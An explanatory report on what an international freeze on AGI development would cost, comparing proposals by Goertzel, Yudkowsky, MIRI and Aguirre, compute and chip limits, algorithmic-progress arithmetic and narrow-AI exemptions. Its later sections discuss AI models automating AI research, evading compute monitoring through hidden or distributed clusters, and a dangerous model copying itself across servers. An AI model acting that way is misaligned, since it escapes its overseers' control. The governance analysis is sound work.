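# Economic and scientific costs of freezing computing progress to block AGI

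## What a freeze would stop and who has proposed one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than humans at all of them. Several large companies are openly trying to build both. Some researchers think that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would escape human control and kill everyone, and they want governments to stop the work worldwide until somebody knows how to do it safely. Such a freeze would halt progress in AI and, in some proposals, in computer chips, software and neighbouring sciences. How much it would set back the economy and science depends heavily on how much of computing it covers.

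### Why compute and methods both matter

A modern AI model is a set of numbers called weights, and the biggest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Training creates the model by running a program that works through enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Inference is running the finished model, as when someone asks a chatbot a question. Training a leading model occupies many thousands of specialised chips for months, while running it takes far less hardware.

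Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, or the hardware that supplies it. Engineers measure training runs in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. They usually measure hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of an H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023, or roughly 10^15 operations a second, whatever chip provides it.

More compute makes a model more capable because it allows more weights, which can hold more patterns, and more training data, which sets the weights better. Better methods can produce the same gain without more hardware. For instance, a "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its weights on each word, so it takes less compute to train and run than a model of the same size that uses all of them. This kind of improvement, called algorithmic progress, continues even if nobody buys another chip, which is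 why most freeze proposals restrict research as well as hardware.

### From the AI Nanny to a draft treaty

The idea of deliberately holding AI back predates the current boom. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wanted to build AGI himself, raised it in a magazine article, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), and then in a journal paper, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012). Futurists use "the Singularity" to mean a point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Goertzel wanted to delay it by building an AI somewhat smarter than people, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of many robots, which would keep order while humanity worked out what it wanted.

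The Nanny would have orders to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. Goertzel was thinking mainly of AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. The Nanny would also have a strong inhibition against raising its own intelligence quickly. It would hand over control to something smarter after 200 years, a figure he admitted was arbitrary.

Goertzel granted that the scheme was "odious", in the way that government is odious, and one premise of his argument was that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable. But he thought the drawbacks were bearable. To the objection that researchers might find a safe route to superintelligence after only 20 years and then have to wait another 180, he replied that people would be alive and having a pretty good time, so the wait would not be a big deal.

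That answer works only because of the Nanny, which was also ordered to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of food, water, housing and computers. Most of what people hope for from advanced AI would therefore arrive during the wait. Without the Nanny, people would spend those 180 years still exposed to diseases that the missing research would have cured, and many would die of them.

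Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected, according to the LessWrong entry *Nanny AI*, that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of programming a safe superintelligence. If they are right, a Nanny may not be available to enforce a freeze. Humans would then have to enforce it themselves, which Goertzel thought impracticable but the later proposals rely on.

Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In a 2023 essay for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for governments to shut down all large chip clusters, cap training compute, and lower the cap over the years as methods improved, with no exceptions for militaries. He wrote that he might exempt AI trained solely on problems in biology, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters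 at all.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that building superintelligence would kill everyone. Their online supplement discusses how to stop its development on a page titled *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* They want to prevent superintelligence for decades, and because nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds lie, they accept that this "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely". They would end production of new AI chips, and they expect this to have little effect on consumer hardware.

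On another page of the supplement, *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they play down the cost, arguing that most people would not feel the ban. Existing chatbots would stay and society could keep learning to use them, but "ChatGPT wouldn't change quite so often". They admit that the world would miss out on whatever AI might have done at levels between today's and the lethal one, but doubt that many people are clamouring for it. They say people do want medical advances, and they favour exemptions for those.

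### The MIRI agreement

The most detailed proposal came in November 2025 from MIRI's technical governance team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The idea had some public support. In the 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues cite a statement, signed by tens of thousands of people in late 2025, that called for prohibiting superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

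| Activity | Term in the draft | Sense of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 |
| Further training of a finished model | Ban above 10^23 FLOP | By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP in training |
| Smaller training runs | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP, freedom below | About a week's work for 16 H100s |
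| Owning AI chips | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents go to declared, monitored sites within 120 days | About $500,000 of hardware in 2025 |
| Running existing models | Allowed, with monitoring of the larger clusters | Includes chatbots such as ChatGPT |
| Making AI chips | Production continues under monitoring, with a possible cap on yearly output | Enough to replace old chips and expand modestly |
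| Duration | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Possibly decades |

Sixteen H100s, the chip limit, would need about two years to reach the training limit of 10^24 FLOP, so an owner who stays under the chip limit can hardly break the training limit. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach it in under three hours. Ordinary users are far below both limits. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, and that 16 are roughly the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The training ban would be much more restrictive for AI developers. MIRI counted about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, ten times the limit, starting with GPT-4. The freeze would leave those models in place but ban training their successors.

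The draft requires owners to switch off their chips if inspectors cannot tell whether the chips are running an old model or training a new one. Scher and colleagues think that with current technology, the choice is probably between continuous on-site monitoring and shutting chips down until better tools exist. In August 2025, it did not seem obvious to them that existing models could advance superintelligence much just by running. Models are far stronger now. By the team's reasoning, a model that can substantially automate AI research calls for controls on inference as well as training, and they describe inference controls as more invasive. A freeze signed late would therefore probably restrict more of everyday AI use than the one they drafted.

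The limits on research are the least settled part. The November draft restricts work on general-purpose AI that would "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically" cut the compute needed, as well as the design of better AI chips. It doesn't restrict research on particular applications, such as diagnosis or drug discovery. The version that accompanies the book, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same FLOP limits but a much wider research clause, which covers any improvement in how efficiently developers build, deploy or use frontier models, plus every approach to AI other than machine learning. A training method whose only effect was to make chatbots cheaper to run would fall under that clause but might escape the November wording. However, Scher and colleagues write in their commentary on the November draft that the ban would have to reach "all research that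 might make AIs more efficient to train", without the qualifier "dramatically", so a government could read the same article narrowly or broadly, with very different consequences.

The team would lift the restrictions once alignment research (the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) had succeeded for years and experts agreed that its methods worked. They think a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially but still not be enough. A country may leave on twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters.

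Scher and colleagues are candid that all this costs something. They concede that the agreement:

- forgoes beneficial AI capabilities
- opens some paths to authoritarian abuse
- gives up the American lead in AI
- risks leaking secrets through inspections
- imposes costs on industry and financial markets

Elsewhere they grant that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that some researchers may lose their jobs. They argue that the present course poses a greater risk of authoritarianism, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave it in the hands of one to ten people. They hope that the damage to fields outside AI will be negligible. Their list of costs includes no figures, so readers cannot tell whether the economic loss would be comparable to a bad year on the stock market or a generation of lost growth.

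### Three degrees of freeze

The cost of a freeze depends first on how much it stops, and the proposals can be sorted into three degrees. A frontier cap bans only the largest AI training runs. An AI freeze adds bans on research that makes AI more capable and on large unmonitored groups of AI chips. A computing freeze also halts progress in chips, general software methods and related science.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre's proposal is the closest to a frontier cap. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his 2025 essay Keep The Future Human, he would block uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence while letting people keep building many other forms of AI. Yudkowsky's 2023 essay falls between a frontier cap and an AI freeze. He would shut down the big clusters and lower the compute ceiling as methods improve, whereas MIRI would ban research into better methods.

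The MIRI agreement is mainly an AI freeze, but it extends partly into the next degree of freeze. Besides better AI chips, it restricts advances in making "AI-relevant chips or chip components". This could affect phone chips, because the factories that make AI chips use some of the same processes for both. Scher and colleagues expect the spillover to be small, since today's AI chips are easy to recognise by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. But they acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips. The book's draft goes a little further, because it covers approaches to AI that may need no special hardware.

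A LessWrong post, *We Need a Hardware Moratorium Now*, comes even closer to a computing freeze. It proposes halting all production and sale of new AI accelerators for data-centre training clusters, arguing that chip factories, unlike data centres, are hard to hide. The post explicitly acknowledges that a halt would disrupt scientific computing, weather modelling, medical imaging and finance, which use the same chips. Goertzel's Nanny had the widest reach of any proposal because it could also suppress nanotechnology and synthetic biology, though it would have chosen its targets individually.

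None of these proposals would impose a complete computing freeze. A complete freeze is still worth considering because a milder one might have to be expanded that far to keep working.

### One-time losses and slower growth

A freeze can cost money in two ways. It can cause a one-time loss, as chips bought to train ever larger models lose part of their value, share prices fall, and specialists look for other work. Output drops to a lower level and then grows as fast as before. A freeze can also lower the growth rate, so that the economy improves a little less each year than it would have, and these shortfalls compound.

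If an economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year, a one-time loss of 3% leaves it 3% poorer than it would have been, both after one year and after fifty. If the freeze instead cuts annual growth by half a percentage point, to 1.5%, output after *t* years is (1.015/1.02)^*t* times what it would have been. The gap is only about 0.5% after the first year, but it passes 3% in the seventh year and reaches about 14% after thirty years, 22% after fifty, and 63% over Goertzel's 200 years.

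The reassurance that most people would not feel a ban is probably accurate for the first year or two of a well-run AI freeze, when chatbots would keep working and chip owners would keep their property. Growth might even hold up for a while as firms learn to use the models they already have, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out. But a freeze that lasted for decades would do most of its economic damage late, through inventions that were never made, and people would not notice their absence. The economy might catch up quickly once research resumed, but it would not recover the output lost in the meantime.

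The half-point figure is only an illustration. The real figure could be far smaller if a freeze is limited to AI, and larger if it extends to the rest of computing.

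## Why a ban on AGI spreads to ordinary computing

A government that caps training compute to block AGI is trying to ban a level of capability, and it caps compute because compute is what it can measure. A cap set at the frontier binds only the few companies that can afford the largest training runs, so it looks inexpensive. As training methods improve, however, a cap that was safe when the treaty took effect starts to allow dangerous models. The government must then either lower the cap or stop people from looking for better methods, and both responses affect people who have never trained a frontier model.

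### How fast the limit falls

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor *g* each year. The MIRI agreement lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. If that is the largest safe unmonitored cluster today, then the largest safe one after *t* years, in H100-equivalents, is

N(t) = 16 / g^t

*The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett of MIRI, cites estimates of *g* from 3 to 60. At *g* = 3, the limit falls to about five H100s after one year, two after two years, and one after about two and a half years. At *g* = 60, it falls to one H100 in about eight months.

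Scher and colleagues use the lower figure in the draft agreement. In an illustrative calculation in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) find that a model needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. The answer depends partly on what researchers measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both how much less compute is needed to match an earlier score and how much higher a score the same compute can achieve, though only the first gives *g* directly.

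Model size provides further evidence. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) collected test results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach one fixed score had fallen about tenfold in a year. This figure is suggestive, but it shouldn't be treated as an estimate of *g*. A smaller model doesn't necessarily take less compute to train, because a developer can train it for longer, and Puri warns that some developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

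The compute threshold for banned training runs has to fall along with the chip limit. At *g* = 3, a run of 10^22 FLOP, which the draft leaves unrestricted, would in about four years produce what a banned run of 10^24 FLOP produces today.

The second factor is faster chips. The limit counts capacity rather than devices, so faster chips bring ordinary machines closer to it without changing it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per dollar improves about 1.3 times a year. Together with *g* = 3, that divides the price of the largest safe cluster by 3.9 each year. The cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, so it would cost about $130,000 after one year, $33,000 after two and $8,000 after three.

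The table gives the dates for several values of *g*, assuming a home computer with a tenth of an H100's capacity, the low end of MIRI's estimate for consumer hardware. In the last column, home computers also improve by a factor of 1.3 each year.

| Yearly factor *g* | Limit reaches one H100 | Limit reaches a home computer, chips frozen | Limit reaches a home computer, chips improving |
|---|---|---|---|
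| 1 (no progress in methods) | Never | Never | 19 years |
| 1.1 | 29 years | 53 years | 14 years |
| 1.5 | 6.8 years | 12.5 years | 7.6 years |
| 3 | 2.5 years | 4.6 years | 3.7 years |
| 9 | 15 months | 2.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 60 | 8 months | 15 months | 14 months |

Even a complete halt to progress in AI methods would delay AGI by only about 19 years if chips kept improving, because by then an ordinary home computer would have the capacity of 16 H100s. A freeze meant to last many decades would therefore have to hold back consumer chips too.

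The weak point in this arithmetic is the starting limit of 16 H100s, because nobody knows that it is right today and it may be far too cautious. If the true danger level is a hundred times higher, governments could leave the limit alone for another four years at *g* = 3, or another 13 months at *g* = 60. Starting with a higher FLOP cap would also delay the need to tighten it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares bans with starting caps from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and that thousandfold difference amounts to a delay of about six years at *g* = 3 and 20 months at *g* = 60.

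### Lowering the limit or banning the research

If governments keep lowering the limit, inspectors will become unable to spot the hardware well before the limit reaches home computers. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can pick out. A site with 1,000 has chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a twelve-metre container. Governments would have to rely on sales records, informants and searches of ordinary buildings to find clusters of 16 or fewer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think doing so would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

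Chips that count their own operations would make inspection less intrusive, but they would probably arrive too late. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to get into wide use. At *g* = 3, even on the fastest schedule, the limit by then would be about a twenty-sixth of an H100, which is less than a typical home computer.

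A low compute limit would also block many harmless uses. Puri measured the compute needed for disinformation, phishing and voice-cloning campaigns, and for some everyday jobs: recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls, filtering spam and training recommendation engines. Each everyday job needed more compute than any of the campaigns. The campaigns involve crime and propaganda using small models, so they reveal little about how much compute a superintelligence would need. But if dangerous training ever takes as little compute as these campaigns, any limit low enough to stop it would also block the everyday jobs.

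Distributed training, in which developers link many small clusters over the internet and use them as one, could force the limit down faster. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, shrinking the permitted clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though this last measure would mean monitoring ordinary network traffic. American export officials had a related problem with computer speed limits in the 1990s, but they could raise the limits as consumer machines caught up, while a freeze has to lower them.

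One alternative to repeatedly lowering a compute threshold is to limit capability directly. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki 2026), proposes something similar for AI companies, recommending pretraining loss as a shared measure. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means better predictions. A limit on loss would not need updating as training became more efficient, because a more efficient run would reach the same limit sooner. However, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan 2026), lists drawbacks of basing limits on loss, including that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Someone also has to measure the loss, which is possible at a company that cooperates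 but not on a cluster hidden in a container.

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting the research itself. First, if methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, they would eventually make widespread consumer computers dangerous. Second, progress sometimes comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of progress. Another jump of that size would mean lowering the limit from 16 H100s to about two, perhaps with little warning. Third, an approach other than deep learning, which uses large neural networks, might need far less compute, and the chip limit would then offer no protection.

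Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to sustain any restraint for more than a few months. Enforcement would focus more on people than on machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and propose using interviews and whistleblowers to check what those people are working on. Inspectors would also confirm that permitted training runs use only approved methods. Barnett points out that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may not open their classified programmes to a rival's inspectors.

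The MIRI team accepts that the ban may have to be "somewhat broad within AI" but hopes to spare other fields. That is plausible for most of computing, since writing payroll software doesn't require better ways to train chatbots. It is much less plausible for the code that makes chips run faster. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses a technique called warp specialization to divide up the work inside a graphics chip. Computer scientists had published it in 2014 as a way to speed up simulations of burning fuel. A government could forbid AI developers to use such a technique, but it could hardly prevent its discovery without also supervising people who simulate engines.

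### Whether a compute cap would slow research by itself

A research ban would be unnecessary if people needed huge clusters to discover better methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this on 36 innovations used in pretraining two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their predecessors. For each innovation, he added up the FLOPs in the original paper's experiments and calculated the capacity of the hardware. He then counted how many innovations would have fitted under various caps.

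Even very tight caps would have blocked only about half of the innovations. This was true of a cap on total operations (FLOPs) at the level used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and of a hardware cap of eight H100s, half of what the MIRI agreement allows without monitoring. A quarter of the innovations used almost no FLOPs. Many of these were faster ways to do the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training a whole model, though some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time.

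The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with less than a tenth of an H100's capacity. The MIRI agreement would let anyone run an experiment 250 times as large without asking permission.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His count could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the secret methods of closed companies, so the research used more compute than he counted. But researchers who were short of compute would run smaller experiments and abandon the bad ones sooner. The count also treats every innovation as equal. If the half that was possible under the cap contributed little to efficiency, the cap would have slowed progress much more than the count suggests.

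The compute used for a typical innovation is growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that used almost none. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will use 10^24 FLOP and around 1,000 H100s, far more than an unmonitored lab would have. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. But it is hard to know how much of the growth in compute reflects need and how much comes from researchers using whatever they have.

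A better reason to think that a cap might hold *g* down is that some methods save little compute on small training runs and a great deal on large ones. Developers have multiplied the compute budgets of notable models by about 4.1 each year, so a method can seem to improve every year when they are only using it on bigger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) combines new experiments with earlier estimates and finds that growth in compute, rather than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress. If so, a cap that stops budgets from growing would also stop much of the improvement. Small clusters, which are hard to police under a freeze, would gain the least from these methods.

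This result rests on extrapolation from an older network design, and a different baseline would change the numbers, but it is compatible with Barnett's count. A discovery can take little compute to make and still be most useful to people with enormous clusters. Under a cap, researchers could keep making such discoveries, which would have limited effect on what they could legally build but would be available to anyone who later broke the cap.

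### From training models to running them

The controls discussed so far apply to training, but Barnett's *The Closing Window* describes how they could also spread to inference, even while the chip limit remains at 16. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The MIRI agreement permits inference on the assumption that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous.

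A model that can automate AI research breaks that assumption, even if it could do no great harm by itself. Its owner can run many copies on permitted chips and use them to look for better training methods. Interviews with human researchers would then miss much of the work. The methods the copies found would raise *g*, which would lower the chip limit faster, until somebody could train a more dangerous model on unmonitored hardware. To prevent this, governments would have to control how people run the model.

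Barnett describes two ways to enforce a ban on AGI. Inspectors could look for forbidden workloads, such as AI research or the design of biological weapons, or they could check that chips run only approved models. Either way, they would need to bring even small clusters into monitored sites if those clusters could run a dangerous model. A company that rents a few chips for customer service would come under the same controls as an AI laboratory.

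Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because training leaves copies of the weights on many different chips, and no method exists for proving to a rival government that every copy is gone. The weights of the top open models take up only about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. If the developer had already published the weights, Barnett thinks it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running them. He cites a RAND report that considers electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet as ways to stop a dangerous model that could copy itself from server to server, but he warns that even those measures might fail.

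### How close models are to automating AI research

In a November 2026 report from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured each model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Horizons doubled every four months in METR's original tests. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

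Models do worse when success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. So unsupervised models probably couldn't yet take research out of a government's control. But a few people with good judgment could choose the experiments and leave the coding to the models, and a research ban would have to catch small secret projects like that.

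The speed-up inside AI companies may already be large. METR examined one company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check how METR divided up the causes, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

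In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist offers a less alarming explanation. Progress at OpenAI also roughly doubled in pace in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused it. Anthropic's later doubling could be the same one-time change, a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. This is a serious objection to METR's account of the cause, but it doesn't change how capable the models are at research.

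Whether *g* has risen is harder to judge, because capability depends on compute as well as methods. The most striking sign comes from the loss figures Pachocki published for 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that a standard form of the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

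That doesn't mean methods are improving seven times as fast. Another LessWrong writer argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research to a series of larger runs. This would cause a steep drop in loss with no lasting rise in *g*. The broader capability indices that METR compares with the loss data show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use extra output, the text they write while working on a problem.

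*g* has probably risen somewhat, but the published data don't show by how much. If progress in methods has sped up as much as METR thinks progress in capabilities has at Anthropic, one year now brings two years' worth of savings, and *g* rises from 3 to 9. The chip limit would then reach one H100 in 15 months instead of 30. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, it would take between 10 and 23 months.

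A freeze would also change the conditions by holding compute roughly fixed. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) asks whether AI that improves AI could keep accelerating without more chips, and he now thinks this moderately more likely than before. If it could, *g* would keep rising and every date in the table would be too late. The training caps should weaken this loop, because each improved model needs its own training run. But they wouldn't stop existing models from finding methods that work below the caps.

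### What would keep the freeze narrow

The argument that a ban would spread to ordinary computing depends on *g*, and a freeze might keep *g* close to 1. The cap would remove the gains that come from ever larger training runs, and a research ban would remove much of the rest if only a few thousand people were able to break it. At *g* = 1.1, the limit would take 29 years to fall to one H100.

In that case the restrictions would leave most computing alone. People would still buy phones and games, companies would still run databases and websites, and scientists would still run simulations on ordinary processors. The restrictions would affect AI companies, designers of AI chips and some specialists in fast software.

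Consumer chips would still be a problem within about 14 years, even at *g* = 1.1. Governments might avoid this by restricting only the memory and circuits that set AI chips apart and letting the rest of the chip improve. This rule would be much cheaper than halting all chip progress, but it would get harder to apply as manufacturers put small versions of the same circuits into laptops and phones.

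The biggest doubt is whether existing models can do enough research to raise *g* again. A government signing the agreement at the end of 2026 would have to test the strongest of them before it could promise not to restrict inference. If any could do that much research, controls on inference would have to begin on the agreement's first day.

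## Rules for permitting narrow AI and where each one fails

A freeze would cost far less if governments could ban general AI and leave narrow AI alone, which is roughly what most supporters of a freeze want. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, argues that people can have nearly all the benefits they really want from AI without building superhuman general-purpose systems. He distinguishes narrow AI by its predictable scope. A chess program may play moves nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict text, but it turned out to have many abilities its developers had neither planned nor predicted.

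A law needs a more concrete test than predictable scope, one that inspectors can apply, preferably before training ends, because a dangerous model is a problem as soon as it exists. Proposals so far would have inspectors check the size of the training run, the training data, the model's abilities or its developers' methods.

### Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment

The idea of banning only the dangerous part of a technology is older than today's AI models. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in Wired that scientists should give up the most dangerous lines of work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied, most fully in The Singularity Is Near (2005), that giving up whole fields would forfeit their benefits, require something close to a totalitarian state, and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do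 it.

Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained relinquishment" instead. His main example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, under which engineers would agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Other nanotechnology could go ahead, including machines that could copy themselves only with instructions from a central server that somebody could switch off.

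Leaving out the dangerous capability works for nanotechnology, at least in theory, because self-replication is a design feature, and an engineer knows whether a machine carries its own copying instructions. General intelligence is much harder to leave out because developers get it as a by-product of training a big enough model on varied enough data.

Kurzweil himself did not expect the approach to contain AI of human level or above. He thought no purely technical safeguard would work, because a greater intelligence would get around measures devised by a lesser one. Supporters of a freeze can answer that they want to act before any such intelligence exists, while only humans are trying to get around the rules.

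### Training thresholds and biology models

Scher and colleagues settled for a limit on training compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They also like having a numerical limit in the treaty because it leaves less to argue about. The United States and the Soviet Union also chose a numerical limit in 1974, when they capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

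The weakness is that compute measures the size of a training run but not its purpose. ESM3, a model from the company EvolutionaryScale, designs proteins. Its largest version has 98 billion weights and took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 2.78 billion proteins, according to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024). The developers used it to generate a new green fluorescent protein, a type of glowing protein that biologists use as a marker in cells. Science published the work in January 2025, according to EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* page. The MIRI agreement would have made this training run illegal without an exemption.

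So would the run that produced Evo 2, a model of DNA. *Foundation models in plant molecular biology* puts it at up to 40 billion weights and more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. Engineers usually estimate training compute as six operations per weight for each item of data, which gives

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

| Model | What it handles | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with MIRI's limit of 10^24 | Compared with Aguirre's limit of 10^27 |
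|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3 | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | 7% above | About 930 times below |
| Evo 2 | DNA | About 2.2 × 10^24 | 2.2 times above | About 450 times below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Text of all kinds | About 3 × 10^24 | 3 times above | About 330 times below |

The three models used amounts of compute within a factor of three of one another. No compute threshold could have allowed the two biology models and safely excluded the chatbot, because a slightly smaller chatbot would have passed.

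The threshold would have barely affected ESM3, since EvolutionaryScale could have shortened the training run by 7% and ended up with nearly the same model. The makers of Evo 2 would have had to cut it to about 18 billion weights or train it on less than half as much DNA. The bigger loss would come later, from holding biology models near their present size for decades. Size seems to matter for these models. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* found that larger versions responded far better to further training in following instructions, and afterwards solved more of the hardest design problems. If training compute for biology models grew 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable AI models in general, a successor to ESM3 would use 18 times the limit within two years.

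Aguirre would respond by setting the cap at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. Biologists would then have plenty of room without the exemptions they would need under MIRI's cap. But chatbot developers could also train models with hundreds of times more compute than DeepSeek-V3, and better methods would make those models stronger still, so the higher cap would need a second rule to block AGI.

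### Limits on subject and training data

In his TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky attached two further conditions to his possible exception for biology. Developers could not train the model on text from the internet, and they would have to stop training before it started "talking or planning".

The condition on data is the more practical of the two. The MIRI draft already requires developers to give inspectors access to all the training data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors could easily tell protein sequences from data scraped from the web. ESM3 and Evo 2 would probably meet the condition. For models that learn from molecules, images of cells or weather records, a rule about data separates narrow from general AI far better than a rule about compute.

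This rule works less well where the useful knowledge is in writing. Much of what biologists know is in journal articles, and a model that proposes drug targets would benefit from training on them. A model trained on enough articles can also write English and answer questions. Some people call language models narrow because developers train them only to predict words. Aguirre considers this misleading, since predicting text well takes so many different abilities.

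A rule that permits models trained on a single subject can also fail because some subjects are dangerous. A model trained only on computer code is narrow by any rule about data. Yet code includes the programs that train AI, and a sufficiently good coding model could automate the research that a freeze is most meant to stop. Governments would therefore have to list the safe subjects, and biology might be hard to keep on that list. Aguirre suggests that an expert virology system should face extra scrutiny even if it is narrow and takes no actions of its own. The danger is that people could misuse it, which has little to do with losing control of a superintelligence, but governments would be unlikely to ignore that danger when negotiating an exemption for biology.

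The condition about talking and planning depends on a model's abilities, which developers could only determine by testing the model repeatedly during training. Compute thresholds were meant to avoid this problem.

Yudkowsky is willing to drop the exception because he thinks a mistake would kill everyone, and losing some biology models matters little by comparison. An exemption for biology would complicate a treaty, for the reasons above. Any estimate of the losses from his 2023 proposal should include large biology models.

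### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Keep The Future Human, the later version of Aguirre's essay, adds a test of what a system can do. Aguirre thinks the worst risks come from systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once, and he defines each property with examples.

- Strong autonomy means that a system can carry out tasks of many steps, or complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight, or that somebody could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify. GPT-4 does not.
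- Strong generality means a wide range of uses, including tasks for which nobody specifically trained the system, and a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, does not.
- Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best, and doing so across a broad range of tasks if the system is general. AlphaFold qualifies, as does o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. GPT-4 does not.

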